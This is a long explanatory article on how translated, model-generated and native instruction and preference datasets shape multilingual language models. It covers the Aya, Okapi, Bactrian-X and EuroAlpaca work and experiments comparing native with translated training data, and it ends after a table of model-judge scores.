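# Biases in translated and model-generated instruction datasets, and the need for human-written baselines

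## What are instruction and preference datasets, and who writes them?

A language model first learns from a very large body of text by predicting how each passage continues. This gives it grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of factual knowledge, but doesn't reliably teach it to answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it again on much smaller datasets made for the purpose, a stage called post-training. An instruction dataset pairs requests with answers. A preference dataset gives two or more answers to each request and records which one a person or a program judged better.

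Early projects paid people to write and judge instruction and preference data. Most of it now comes from cheaper sources. Developers translate English datasets by machine (translated data) or have a language model produce the requests, answers or judgements (model-generated or synthetic data). Native data, which fluent speakers write from scratch in their own language, is a small share of the total. The origin matters because translation systems and language models leave errors, habits of phrasing and viewpoints in the text they produce, and a model trained on that text learns to reproduce them. To detect these traces, researchers compare results on translated or model-generated data with results on a smaller set written by people, called a human-written baseline.

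### What the records look like

An instruction record contains a request and an answer. Many datasets split the request into an instruction and an optional input to work on, such as an article to summarise. The instruction record below is shortened from a real one in the multilingual collection that *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes. The preference record is invented.

| Record | Field | Text |
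|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | Qui a écrit le livre La Sagouine? (Who wrote the book *La Sagouine*?) |
| | Input | (empty) |
| | Output | Antonine Maillet a écrit La Sagouine en 1971. (Antonine Maillet wrote *La Sagouine* in 1971.) |
| Preference | Request | Who wrote the book *La Sagouine*? |
| | Chosen answer | Antonine Maillet, an Acadian writer, in 1971. |
| | Rejected answer | It is a famous French novel by Victor Hugo. |

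The full French answer goes on to discuss the Acadians, the French speakers of Canada's east coast. A dataset translated from English would probably not contain the question.

### How training uses them

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers in an instruction dataset. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, in its standard form:

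$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, and π with the subscript θ is the model with its adjustable weights θ. The term π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer given the request, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. This loss is called the negative log-likelihood. Models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the request and the tokens before it. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, and training adjusts the weights to make such unlikely tokens more likely. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compute the loss only on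 the answer's tokens, so the model uses the request as context but isn't trained to predict it.

The formula does not distinguish true answers from false ones, or idiomatic Russian from stiff Russian. If a translation system produced *y*, training makes the model more likely to imitate that system's wording.

Preference training needs a way to turn choices into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

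$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chosen answer is *y* with the subscript *w* (for winner), and the rejected one has the subscript *l* (for loser). The function *r* gives each answer a score, and the logistic function σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance. A reward model learns *r* from preference data by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, and its scores then guide further training of the language model. Because the probability depends only on the difference between scores, a pair of poor answers counts as much as a pair of good ones.

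Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Banerjee and colleagues train with it, and their loss amounts to this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\right], \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

The reference model (subscript "ref") is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β controls how far the new model may move away from it. The gain *g* of an answer is its log-probability under the new model minus its log-probability under the frozen copy, so the loss falls when the chosen answer gains more than the rejected one. The loss has the same logistic form as Bradley–Terry but uses the model's own probabilities in place of the score. Either way, the model learns whatever regularly separates chosen from rejected answers, which may be correctness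 but may also be length or tone.

Several experiments in later sections save memory with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights and trains only pairs of small matrices added alongside some of them. Chen and colleagues, for example, added these pairs alongside the query, key and value matrices in the attention layers. They used a rank of 8, where the rank is the inner dimension of each pair and limits how much the pair can change the model.

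### Sorting datasets by origin

The labels "human" and "synthetic" often describe only part of a dataset. The request, the answer and the choice between answers can each come from a person, a translation system or a model. The table sorts nine widely used datasets by the source of each part. It draws largely on the inventories in Singh and colleagues and in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025).

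| Dataset | Request | Answer | Choice between answers | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | People | None | English |
| OpenAssistant | People | People | People | Mainly English |
| Aya Dataset | People | People | None | 65 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People | 25 models | None | Mainly English |
| Bactrian-X | Translation system | Model | None | 52 |
| Okapi | Translation system | Translation system | Model | 26 |
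| Alpaca | Model | Model | None | English |
| Magpie | Model | Model | None | Mainly English |
| UltraFeedback | People and models | Several models | Model | English |

Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's 15,000 pairs. LMSYS-Chat-1M records what people typed to chatbots on a public website and the replies they got. GPT-3.5 wrote both the requests and the answers in Alpaca's 52,000 pairs, and Magpie drew both from models that had already been through post-training. Unlike the others, UltraFeedback is built around comparisons. Several models answer each request, and a model judge, which is a language model that grades answers in place of a person, compares the results.

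Okapi and Bactrian-X both began with English requests. Okapi translated both the requests and their answers. Bactrian-X translated only the requests and had a GPT model write the answers directly in each language. Chen and colleagues explain that the purpose was to avoid translationese, the literal phrasing and simpler vocabulary that mark translated text. The Bactrian-X answers therefore reflect the GPT model's writing patterns rather than a translation system's.

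A single dataset can also combine human, translated and model-generated text. Ma and colleagues took 453,889 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and replaced the original replies with new ones from two newer open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B. For a Japanese version, they first translated the requests with DeepL. Their inventory lists the Japanese requests as human because people thought of the questions, although the Japanese text is machine-translated.

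Licences are also an unreliable guide to where a dataset's text came from. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-SFT* that many datasets with permissive licences contain text from commercial models such as GPT-4 or Gemini, whose terms forbid using their output to train competitors. They considered 59 datasets for a collection in five European languages and rejected 45 because of the licence or the origin of the text.

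### The Aya Dataset and the Aya Collection

Volunteers wrote and edited the Aya Dataset, a collection of instruction data in many languages, in a year-long project organised by Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere. In total, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. On the project's website, they could write a new request and answer in their own language, edit an existing pair, or rate other people's work. New pairs went to other speakers of the language for editing, and edited pairs then went on for rating. Contributors earned two leaderboard points for an original pair and up to three for a reworked one. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality score based on peer ratings, and answers grew noticeably longer.

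The result is 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, ranging from 14,597 pairs in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. Contributors wrote 138,844 of the pairs from scratch. The other 65,270 are edits, of which 43,641 revise another contributor's original. The remaining edits started from older material: 11,013 from datasets that had been turned into requests with a template, 7,757 from machine translations and 2,859 from xP3, an earlier multilingual collection. An edit qualified if it changed at least five characters in the request and answer together. Some pairs that began as machine translations may therefore have kept nearly all of their wording, but all such pairs together make up less than 4% of the dataset.

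Volunteer work on this scale is easily disrupted. Work on Burmese started well, with 35 contributors, but civil war in Myanmar forced them to withdraw. The coordinator for Armenian dropped out because of a conflict in Armenia.

The same team also released the Aya Collection, which has 513 million pairs, about 2,500 times as many, in 114 languages. The difference comes from two shortcuts, templating and machine translation. In templating, a fluent speaker writes a request with blanks once, and a program fills the blanks from each row of an existing dataset. For example, a table of labelled film reviews can become thousands of requests to say whether a review is favourable. The team applied templates to 44 datasets. They also translated 19 datasets into 101 languages with the open model NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), leaving out Arabic in Latin script and Minangkabau in Arabic script after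 finding significant errors in the output.

Contributors who rated samples approved of about 81% of the original Aya pairs, about 50% of the xP3 pairs, and more than half of the pairs from the translated datasets. The raters were largely the people who had written the original pairs, or their fellow volunteers, so the gap may partly reflect their own idea of a good pair. The team kept 1,750 of the original pairs out of training to use as test questions in the Aya Evaluation Suite.

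### Why translation and generation became the default

Prices show the same pattern as the Aya numbers. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled preference example costs 1.30 dollars, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. An example that open models generate and judge costs them one to two cents. A thousand dollars therefore buys 769 human-labelled examples or, for ordinary requests for help, about 98,000 model-generated ones. The human figure covers only labour, and the datasets compared are in English. Finding and training writers for a language with few speakers online could easily cost more. Open preference datasets are also much scarcer than open instruction datasets, according to *TaP* (2025), and both are mostly in English, so a developer who wants preference data in another language often has little to start from except English data or a model.

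Recent open models also learn from instruction data generated by other models. For the chat data behind *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), engineers at NVIDIA took opening requests from LMArena and WildChat, two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. GLM-5, a Chinese open model, wrote several answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best. When a conversation needed another turn, GLM-5 also wrote the user's message. For languages other than English, the engineers combined existing sentence-by-sentence translations with new translations of English examples in mathematics, code and science. They used DeepSeek-V3 to translate these examples into Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. Their description of the multilingual data lists no instruction data originally written in a language other than English.

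Data for smaller languages is more of a mixture of human-written, translated and model-generated text. The Estonian data for *EstLLM* (2026) includes questions about the language answered by experts, translated requests, and Magpie-style pairs generated by Google's Gemma 3. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) likewise combines human-written, generated and translated conversations. *Apertus* (2025), from Switzerland, uses about 4.2 million fine-tuning examples. Of these, 46,170 are for Romansh, a language with about 60,000 speakers, and are built around dictionary entries, translated sentences and idioms.

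To build its preference dataset, the Apertus team had five models answer existing requests. A reward model scored the answers to 380,537 uncontroversial requests. For another 72,698 requests, on questions where people's values differ, a model judge graded each answer against a charter of eleven principles. Human input came through the charter, which the team wrote and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about. Those who took a side agreed with the principles 97% of the time on average. The survey did not ask whether they agreed with the judge's grades, which would have been stronger evidence than agreement with the principles.

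The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, lists its data sources in *Olmo 3* (2025). The fine-tuning data for the smaller of its two reasoning models has 2.27 million examples, including 98,597 from Aya and 6,800 from OpenAssistant. The table above lists both datasets as human-written, but the institute used their requests and had the model DeepSeek R1 write new answers with reasoning steps. For the preference data, a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) wrote every chosen answer, and a related model with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected one. The institute always counted the larger model's answer as the better one, without having a person or a model compare the two.

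## What goes wrong when an English instruction dataset is translated?

Translation damages some records in an English instruction dataset, whether its makers translate every field, as for Okapi, or only the requests, as for Bactrian-X. It can break the task, make the language unnatural, or produce fluent text about topics that mean little to speakers of the target language.

### Two ways to translate a dataset

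Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Okapi*, took Alpaca's English records, had a language model write 106,000 more by the same method, and used ChatGPT to translate them all. They sent each record with its instruction, input and output as named fields. They instructed ChatGPT to keep the field names in English, translate only the comments in any program code, and use wording that native speakers would find natural. They translated the answers because they expected ChatGPT to invent facts and reason badly more often if it composed them in other languages.

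Other projects used ordinary translation systems. In *TaCo*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2023) translated Alpaca and Dolly with Google Cloud Translation to make MITS, a dataset in 132 languages. For the translated part of the Aya Collection, Singh and colleagues used NLLB, which translates one sentence at a time and so can't use the request to interpret the answer. Its quality also varies widely between languages. NLLB averaged 48 across the project's languages on chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, and scored 11 in the worst.

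For *Bactrian-X*, Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) removed requests containing programming-related keywords, translated the rest with Google Translate, and had GPT-3.5 answer each one in the language of the translation. Translating the requests cost about $10,000, and generating the answers cost about $3,000. Native speakers gave more than 80% of the Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese answers one of the top two grades out of four, but gave many of the Tamil and Burmese answers lower grades. GPT-3.5 wrote less well in those two languages, which is the risk that worried the Okapi team.

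Upadhayay and Behzadan, like the Bactrian-X team, checked their translations by round-trip translation, which means translating a sample back into English and comparing it with the original. The Bactrian-X requests averaged 48 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared word sequences. Mongolian scored lowest, at 28. This check can detect lost content, but it misses much of the damage described below. An idiom translated word for word usually comes back intact, so a literal translation can score higher than a natural one.

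### Broken tasks

After translation, the fields of a record may no longer fit together. *EUROALPACA* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) gives an example from Alpaca.

| Field | English record | Every field translated | Record rebuilt in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Edit the following sentence to correct the grammar and syntax errors. | Modifie la phrase suivante pour corriger les erreurs de grammaire et de syntaxe. | (same as the translation) |
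| Input | You was late to the party. | Tu étais en retard à la fête. | Tu était en retard à la fête. |
| Output | You were late to the party. | Tu étais en retard à la fête. | Tu étais en retard à la fête. |

The instruction keeps its meaning in translation. The English input contains a deliberate error, *was* after *you*, but the translator writes a correct French sentence. The output, which was already correct, becomes the same French sentence. The record now asks for a correction and gives an unchanged copy as the answer. Training on this record teaches a model to leave a sentence unchanged when asked to correct it. The rebuilt version restores the exercise with a French error, using *était*, which goes with *he* or *she*, after *tu*.

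Each French sentence is good French, so someone checking the fields one at a time would not notice the problem. Human and machine translators tend to smooth out oddities in their source, which *Lost in Translationese?* (2023) describes as over-normalising to the target language. This smoothing is often useful, but here it removed the oddity that the exercise was about.

Kim and Park (2024), in *InstaTrans*, found the same problem in Korean. They translated 30 Alpaca records of each of several kinds and had GPT-4 grade, from 0 to 100, how much meaningful information each Korean record contained. Google's translations averaged 51 on correction tasks and 82 on ordinary ones, and GPT-4's own translations averaged 51 and 78. The figures are rough because there were so few records and a model graded them, but all four translation systems tested showed a gap of more than 25 points. The chat models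 also often answered the request instead of translating it.

Translation also breaks records that depend on how words sound or are spelled. One Alpaca record asks for words that rhyme with *cat* and answers *bat*, *rat* and *hat*. The German version asks for rhymes with *Katze* and answers *Fledermaus*, *Ratte* and *Hut*. Each word is translated correctly, but none of the answers rhymes with *Katze*. A better translation system wouldn't help, because the record needs a new cue word and a new list. The same problem affects a record that asks for a five-letter word beginning with *d* and ending with *s*. In Spanish, the answer *dress* becomes *vestido*, which meets none of these conditions.

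### Unnatural language

A translated record can preserve the original task and still read like a translation. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) defines translationese as systematic statistical deviation from comparable texts originally written in the target language. Because this deviation is a pattern across many sentences, a translation can show translationese even if it is accurate and each sentence is acceptable.

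*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) groups the features of translationese under four headings. Interference is the transfer of source-language patterns. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) gives a typical example: "a silly thing happened" becomes *en fånig sak hände*, which keeps the English noun "thing", where a Swede would more likely write *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). Simplification means plainer syntax and a narrower vocabulary. Normalisation is a preference for standard phrasing, as when a translator corrects a grammar error in the source. Explicitation means spelling out what the original left implicit.

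Correcting a machine translation by hand (post-editing) doesn't remove these features. Toral compared post-edited text with human translations made from scratch, in five translation directions. The post-edited text was simpler and more standardised, and kept more of the source language's patterns.

Newer systems translate more idiomatically, but the problem remains. Kunz and colleagues collected 600 film-subtitle lines that OPUS-MT, a small specialised translation system, had rendered in unnatural Swedish, and had GPT-5 translate the same lines. In one, "It's got good bones" describes a house. OPUS-MT translated "bones" literally, while GPT-5 wrote that the house had good basic prerequisites, which conveys the meaning but loses the image. A Swede would say *bra stomme*, a good frame. An annotator judged GPT-5's version as good as the human translation in about 40% of cases and better in 6%.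 Because the lines were chosen for OPUS-MT's unnatural translations, GPT-5 would probably have less trouble with ordinary text.

Asking a model for natural wording, as the Okapi prompt did, seems to help little. In *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three professional translators marked unnatural passages in translations between English and Chinese and from German into English. In more than 40% of GPT-4's translations, such passages made up over a fifth of the text. A prompt that asked for natural style did not reliably lower that share and sometimes raised it. When GPT-4 instead revised its own finished translation, the share fell from 43% to 25%. The team traced part of the problem to the data used to train models to translate. In over a third of 500 sampled training examples, unnatural passages also made up more than a fifth of the text.

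Text that a model writes directly in the target language, like the Bactrian-X answers, can have similar features. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier that could tell original European Parliament speeches from human translations with over 99% accuracy in German and Spanish. They then had two models write speeches directly in each language. The classifier labelled 60% of the German speeches by Gemini 2.0 Flash as translated, and 38% of those by Llama 3.3. The Spanish figures were 57% and 35%.

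Readers may not notice that a model's text resembles a translation. A native speaker who judged a small sample marked none of Gemini's German sentences as translated. The classifier relied heavily on the frequency of common words such as *auch* ("also"), which appears more often in original German. The models may have learned these frequencies from translated text on the web, or they may process other languages partly through English. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also didn't test GPT-3.5, which wrote the Bactrian-X answers.

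### Foreign content, names and gender

Translation also keeps the subjects that English-speaking writers chose. When Singh and colleagues selected Dolly prompts for a multilingual test, reviewers went through 500 and removed those tied too closely to one place or culture, such as questions about why American football is called football and which Australian cities lie on which coast. The translated training data, however, includes all of Dolly. A model trained on it can therefore learn to answer questions about American sport in fluent Yoruba while seeing few examples of what Yoruba speakers are likely to ask.

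Names are another source of errors. One Dolly question asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". The bleak is a small European fish, but NLLB translated both words as adjectives, *Desanimado o cansado* ("discouraged or tired"). A professional editor restored the fish's Spanish name, *alburno*, but the question was no longer difficult, because the difficulty in English comes from both options looking like adjectives.

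The same Spanish phrase shows how gender enters a translation. English adjectives have no gender, while *desanimado* and *cansado* are masculine. In a list of words, the masculine is the dictionary form, but in "I am tired" the translator must choose a gender for the speaker. The clue may be in another sentence or field, which a system that translates one sentence at a time can't use. As a result, a woman's request for advice can be paired with an answer addressed to a man.

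### What EuroAlpaca found and repaired

Sant and colleagues estimated how many of the 51,760 records in Alpaca Cleaned, a corrected edition of Alpaca, would break in translation. They sorted the failures into six types and tried to repair the broken records.

| What causes the failure | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The task is about English forms | Correct the grammar; sort words alphabetically | Write a similar exercise in the target language |
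| Limits on letters, words or sounds | Find a rhyme; write exactly ten words | Find new material that meets the limit |
| Idioms and other local expressions | Explain "It's raining cats and dogs" | Use a local idiom instead |
| Text that must stay exact | Program code, web addresses, file paths | Leave the field alone |
| Fixed labels or formats | Answer only "True" or "False" | Leave the field alone |
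| Fields in different languages | Translate a sentence from English into French | Translate the instruction but not the sentence or its French version |

By this sorting, 27,946 records (54.0%) could be translated whole, 12,726 (24.6%) needed at least one field left unchanged, and 11,088 (21.4%) had to be rebuilt. Of the records to be rebuilt, 42% were grammar and spelling exercises, and another 21% were tasks with limits on letters or characters.

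Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, did most of the sorting. It was instructed to reject a record for translation whenever it was uncertain, so the 21.4% may be somewhat high. The sorting also had no category for foreign subject matter, so a Spanish record about the US Supreme Court passed without any adaptation to Spain or Latin America. The 54% therefore covers tasks that still work after translation, whether or not their content suits the new readers.

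The pipeline has five steps:

1. Gemma 4 labels each English record with a type of task and a subject area.
2. It decides whether the task would survive translation. Fixed rules can overrule it and reject, for example, any exercise about rhyme.
3. For each record that passes, it marks every field for translation or for copying unchanged.
4. NLLB translates the marked fields. Gemma 4 writes a new equivalent for each record that failed step 2.
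5. Gemma 4 checks every finished record for contradictions, bad grammar, literal phrasing and stray English, and edits it where necessary.

The team ran this for 50 European languages, from German to Friulian, and then fine-tuned four small models that had already been through post-training, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For every model and language, they used low-rank adaptation to train one version on data that NLLB had translated field by field, one on the repaired data before the final check, and one on the finished EuroAlpaca. This gave 600 training runs, with the same settings for all three versions of a given model and language.

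The evaluation used two tests. European-IFEval contains requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a required number of items or a forbidden word. The Aya Evaluation Suite has open-ended requests with reference answers, which were available for 36 of the languages. ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and BERTScore compares their meaning. The table gives averages over the four models.

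| Training data | Instruction-following accuracy | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original models) | 0.309 | 0.124 | 0.835 |
| Every field translated | 0.217 | 0.203 | 0.860 |
| Repaired, before the final check | 0.312 | 0.207 | 0.862 |
| EuroAlpaca | 0.349 | 0.223 | 0.870 |

Training on the directly translated data cut instruction-following accuracy by 30% but made the answers more similar to the references. A developer who measured only similarity would have concluded that the translated data had helped. The loss of accuracy is plausible, because a model trained on broken records, such as one that gives *vestido* as a five-letter word beginning with *d*, learns to ignore such conditions.

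The way the references were made may also partly explain the rise in similarity. For 31 of the 36 languages, the Aya suite has only prompts that NLLB translated from English, so the reference answers are presumably NLLB translations too. Models trained on NLLB's output would then get higher similarity scores for writing like NLLB.

### How much of the gain comes from repairing tasks?

The repaired data, EuroAlpaca, scored higher than the directly translated data for every model in every language, in all 200 comparisons. The test was machine-translated for 30 of the languages, but people wrote, translated or checked it for the other 20, and the result was the same there. Each version was trained with only one random seed, so the study does not show how much scores vary by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.132 that appears 200 times, but it could explain some of the smaller differences.

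The reason EuroAlpaca beat the original models is less clear. Gemma 4, which is eight to ten times the size of the models in the experiment, wrote a fifth of the records from scratch and could edit the rest in the final check. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on a stronger model's text. Before the final check, when Gemma 4 had written only the rebuilt records, accuracy was 0.312, almost the same as that of the original models. Preserving and rebuilding the tasks had undone the harm of translation but added little else. Nearly all the improvement over the original models, 0.037 of 0.040, came after Gemma 4 had gone over the whole dataset.

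Two further experiments would have made the cause of the improvement clearer. In one, Gemma 4 would polish the directly translated records without treating broken tasks differently. In the other, the developers would delete the 11,088 problem records instead of replacing them, which would show whether the new exercises are worth the effort. The improvement also varied by model. Tiny Aya, a multilingual model, rose from 0.421 to 0.499, but Llama 3.2 rose only from 0.305 to 0.310, which could be chance.

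Some of the repairs are also flawed. In one published example, Gemma 4 was supposed to rebuild a Catalan haiku in the correct form, but the first and last lines have four syllables each instead of the five in the English original. Sant and colleagues checked only a small sample of the output by hand, and they warn that Gemma 4's knowledge limits the quality in small languages such as Latgalian and Lombard.

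The directly translated data was also a weak comparison, because it came from NLLB, a 2022 model that translates one sentence at a time. Some recent projects, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, translate with large general-purpose models instead. Sant and colleagues also trained the same four models on the Alpaca portions of older datasets. MITS, translated with Google's translation service, scored 0.289 against EuroAlpaca's 0.359 on the 38 languages they share. Okapi came much closer, with 0.377 against 0.397 on 17 languages, even though ChatGPT had translated every field except program code. The English answers behind these datasets differ, so this is not a clean test of translation systems, but it suggests that a more capable translator would cause a smaller loss than the severe one seen with NLLB.

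Bactrian-X scored higher than EuroAlpaca on 20 shared languages, 0.401 against 0.385, without any repair of broken tasks. Sant and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-3.5 wrote its answers directly in the target language, so they respond to the translated request. Given the French sentence with no error in it, for example, a model can reply that nothing needs correcting. The example is still useless as a correction exercise, but its answer is no longer false. EuroAlpaca came closer to the reference answers on the Aya suite, with a ROUGE-L of 0.232 against 0.217. With one seed per run, neither difference is large enough to settle which dataset is better.

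## Does training on translated text make a model worse?

Translating Alpaca field by field cut instruction-following accuracy in the EuroAlpaca experiment. That experiment had no native training data, so it can't show whether translated data is worse than data written in the language. Chen and colleagues compared the two directly and found that native data gave better results on some tests, while the data's origin made little difference on others. Later experiments measured how natural a model's language is, and some found clearer harm.

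### Why the answer isn't obvious

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that fine-tuning mostly teaches a strong model the form of an answer, while its knowledge comes from earlier training. If this is right, flaws in translated data should matter little. A stiffly translated Swedish answer still shows the model that it should answer the question in Swedish and roughly how long the answer should be.

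A Finnish experiment in *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) fits this view. After fine-tuning on English data alone, the model could follow Finnish instructions, but fewer than half of its answers were in Finnish. Adding about 400 Finnish examples brought its accuracy within two percentage points of what it reached with the full Finnish set, which was ten times as large.

The opposite is also plausible, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the wording and subjects of the answers as well as their form. Both expectations could be partly right. If fine-tuning changes a model's phrasing but not its knowledge, translated data will hurt its results on a test of style but not on an exam.

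### The comparison with native data

Chen and colleagues used 3,854 Spanish, 423 Russian and 3,944 Chinese native pairs from the Aya Dataset. For each language, they drew the same number of pairs from Aya's English part and translated them twice, once with Google Translate and once with Cohere's language model Command R. They then fine-tuned eight base models (models that have not yet been through post-training): Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of Gemma, and five sizes of Qwen1.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning run used one language and one version of the data.

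The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen1.5-14B. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on TyDi QA, where they measure the overlap between the model's answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Content | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, exact match | Find the answer in a passage; translated from English by people | 36.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 |
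| TyDi QA | Questions written by Russian speakers | 34.4 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| CMMLU | Multiple-choice exams from Chinese sources | 78.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| MGSM | School mathematics; translated from English by people | 52.8 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from English | 58.3 | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| MMLU, human-translated | The same exams, in Spanish and Chinese only | 59.2 | 56.4 | 55.7 |

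The difference is clearest on XQuAD, where all eight models scored higher with native data than with either translation. An exact match requires the model to give the reference answer and nothing else, so a wordy model scores badly even when it is right. Chen and colleagues also counted answers that contained the reference anywhere. On this measure, Qwen1.5-14B scored 58.1 with native data, compared with 42.4 and 46.1 with the translations, so wordiness doesn't explain the gap.

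Every model also scored highest on CMMLU with native data, usually by a few points, as did five of the eight on TyDi QA. Native data had no consistent advantage on MGSM, where Gemma 7B, for example, scored 32.5 with native data and 36.8 with Google's translation. On machine-translated MMLU, native data's two-point lead in the table disappeared when Chen and colleagues changed the training settings, and Gemma 7B again did slightly better with translated data.

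Translation quality doesn't seem to explain why MMLU shows so little difference between training on native and translated data. Professional translators produced the second version of the exams, and no model's score in Spanish or Chinese differed by more than 1.2 points between the two versions. The difference between native and translated training data was also similar in both. Both versions contain the same questions, which came from English.

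Chen and colleagues conclude that differences show up mainly on tests originally written in the language and on tests where the model must compose its answer. MGSM doesn't fit the second part, because the model has to write out its reasoning. The prompt is another possible explanation, since XQuAD was the only one of these tests that they ran without worked examples, and the model could learn the expected form of an answer only from its fine-tuning.

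They also report that native data's lead on XQuAD and open-ended questions grew with the model's score. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the native score is used to calculate the lead. The same calculation would give a correlation of 0.71 for two unrelated sets of scores with the same spread.

### Is the problem the translation or the content?

Unlike native data, data translated from English has translation defects and covers what English speakers wrote about. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese data into English and back, which adds defects but keeps the original content. The round-trip data should do as badly as data translated from English if defects are the main problem, and nearly as well as the native data if content is.

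The table averages their results over five models and, for the two lower rows, over both translation systems.

| Training data | CMMLU (Chinese) | TyDi QA (Russian) |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 59.4 | 31.0 |
| Native, translated into English and back | 58.3 | 29.1 |
| Translated from English | 56.3 | 28.6 |

In Chinese, the round trip lowered scores by 1.1 points, and replacing the content with translated English content lowered them by another 2.0. The round-trip data beat the data translated from English in all ten comparisons, although it had been translated twice and probably contained more defects. Chen and colleagues infer that missing local knowledge does more harm than translation defects.

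The Russian results don't support this. Most of the loss there came from the round trip itself. The round-trip data gave better results than the data translated from English for only two of the five models when Command R was the translator, and for four when Google was. There were only 423 Russian training examples, so these differences may be mostly due to chance.

Even in Chinese, "content" covers more than local knowledge. Different volunteers wrote the English and Chinese parts of Aya, and they may have chosen different kinds of task, written longer or shorter answers, or taken more or less care. Round-trip translation preserves most of these differences too. The experiment shows that something about the Chinese pairs besides their wording was useful for a Chinese exam, but it doesn't identify which feature helped.

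### What a lower learning rate does

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rate one hundred times lower, hoping the model would still learn how to answer but pick up fewer of the flaws. The differences nearly vanished. On XQuAD, Qwen1.5-14B scored 33.4 with native data and 33.6 and 33.5 with the translations, and no model scored more than about one point higher with native data. Chen and colleagues describe the XQuAD gap as always large, but their figures at the lower rate contradict this.

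A rate this low probably changes the model very little, so these scores are a rough guide to what it could do before fine-tuning. By this estimate, Qwen1.5-14B started at about 33.5 on XQuAD. Ordinary training on native data raised the score to 36.5, and training on translated data lowered it to 28.5 or 26.4. The changes on CMMLU were smaller but followed the same pattern. The score started at about 77.8, rose to 78.2 with native data, and fell to 76.2 or 75.8 with translated data. This suggests that the native Chinese pairs taught the model little about China, while the translated pairs made it worse at using what it already knew.

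The pattern differs in other models. Llama 2 scored about 18 on XQuAD at the low learning rate. At the ordinary rate, it scored about 21 with translated data and 30 with native data, so both kinds helped. Lowering the rate can also close the gap between native and translated data by losing some of the benefit of training. Qwen1.5-7B scored 37.0 on TyDi QA with native data at the ordinary rate, but between 22 and 23 with any of the datasets at the lower one. Chen and colleagues give no open-ended results at the lower rate, so it isn't known whether such lightly trained models answer ordinary requests well.

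Training Qwen1.5-14B on eight languages at once, with 241 examples in each, reduced native data's lead over translated data on CMMLU to a point or less. On XQuAD the lead grew, with the model scoring 45.6 after training on native data and 30.8 and 32.2 after training on the two translated datasets.

### The puzzle of the open-ended questions

To test open-ended answers, Chen and colleagues used 50 questions that people had translated from English and 50 written in each language, all from OpenAssistant. Two model judges, GPT-4-Turbo and Command R+, graded every answer from 1 to 5, so a model's total could range from 50 to 250. The table averages the totals over the three languages and all eight models.

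| Questions | Judge | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | GPT-4-Turbo | 166 | 122 | 120 |
| Translated | Command R+ | 155 | 154 | 156 |
| Native | GPT-4-Turbo | 160 | 165 | 156 |
| Native | Command R+ | 159 | 160 | 160 |

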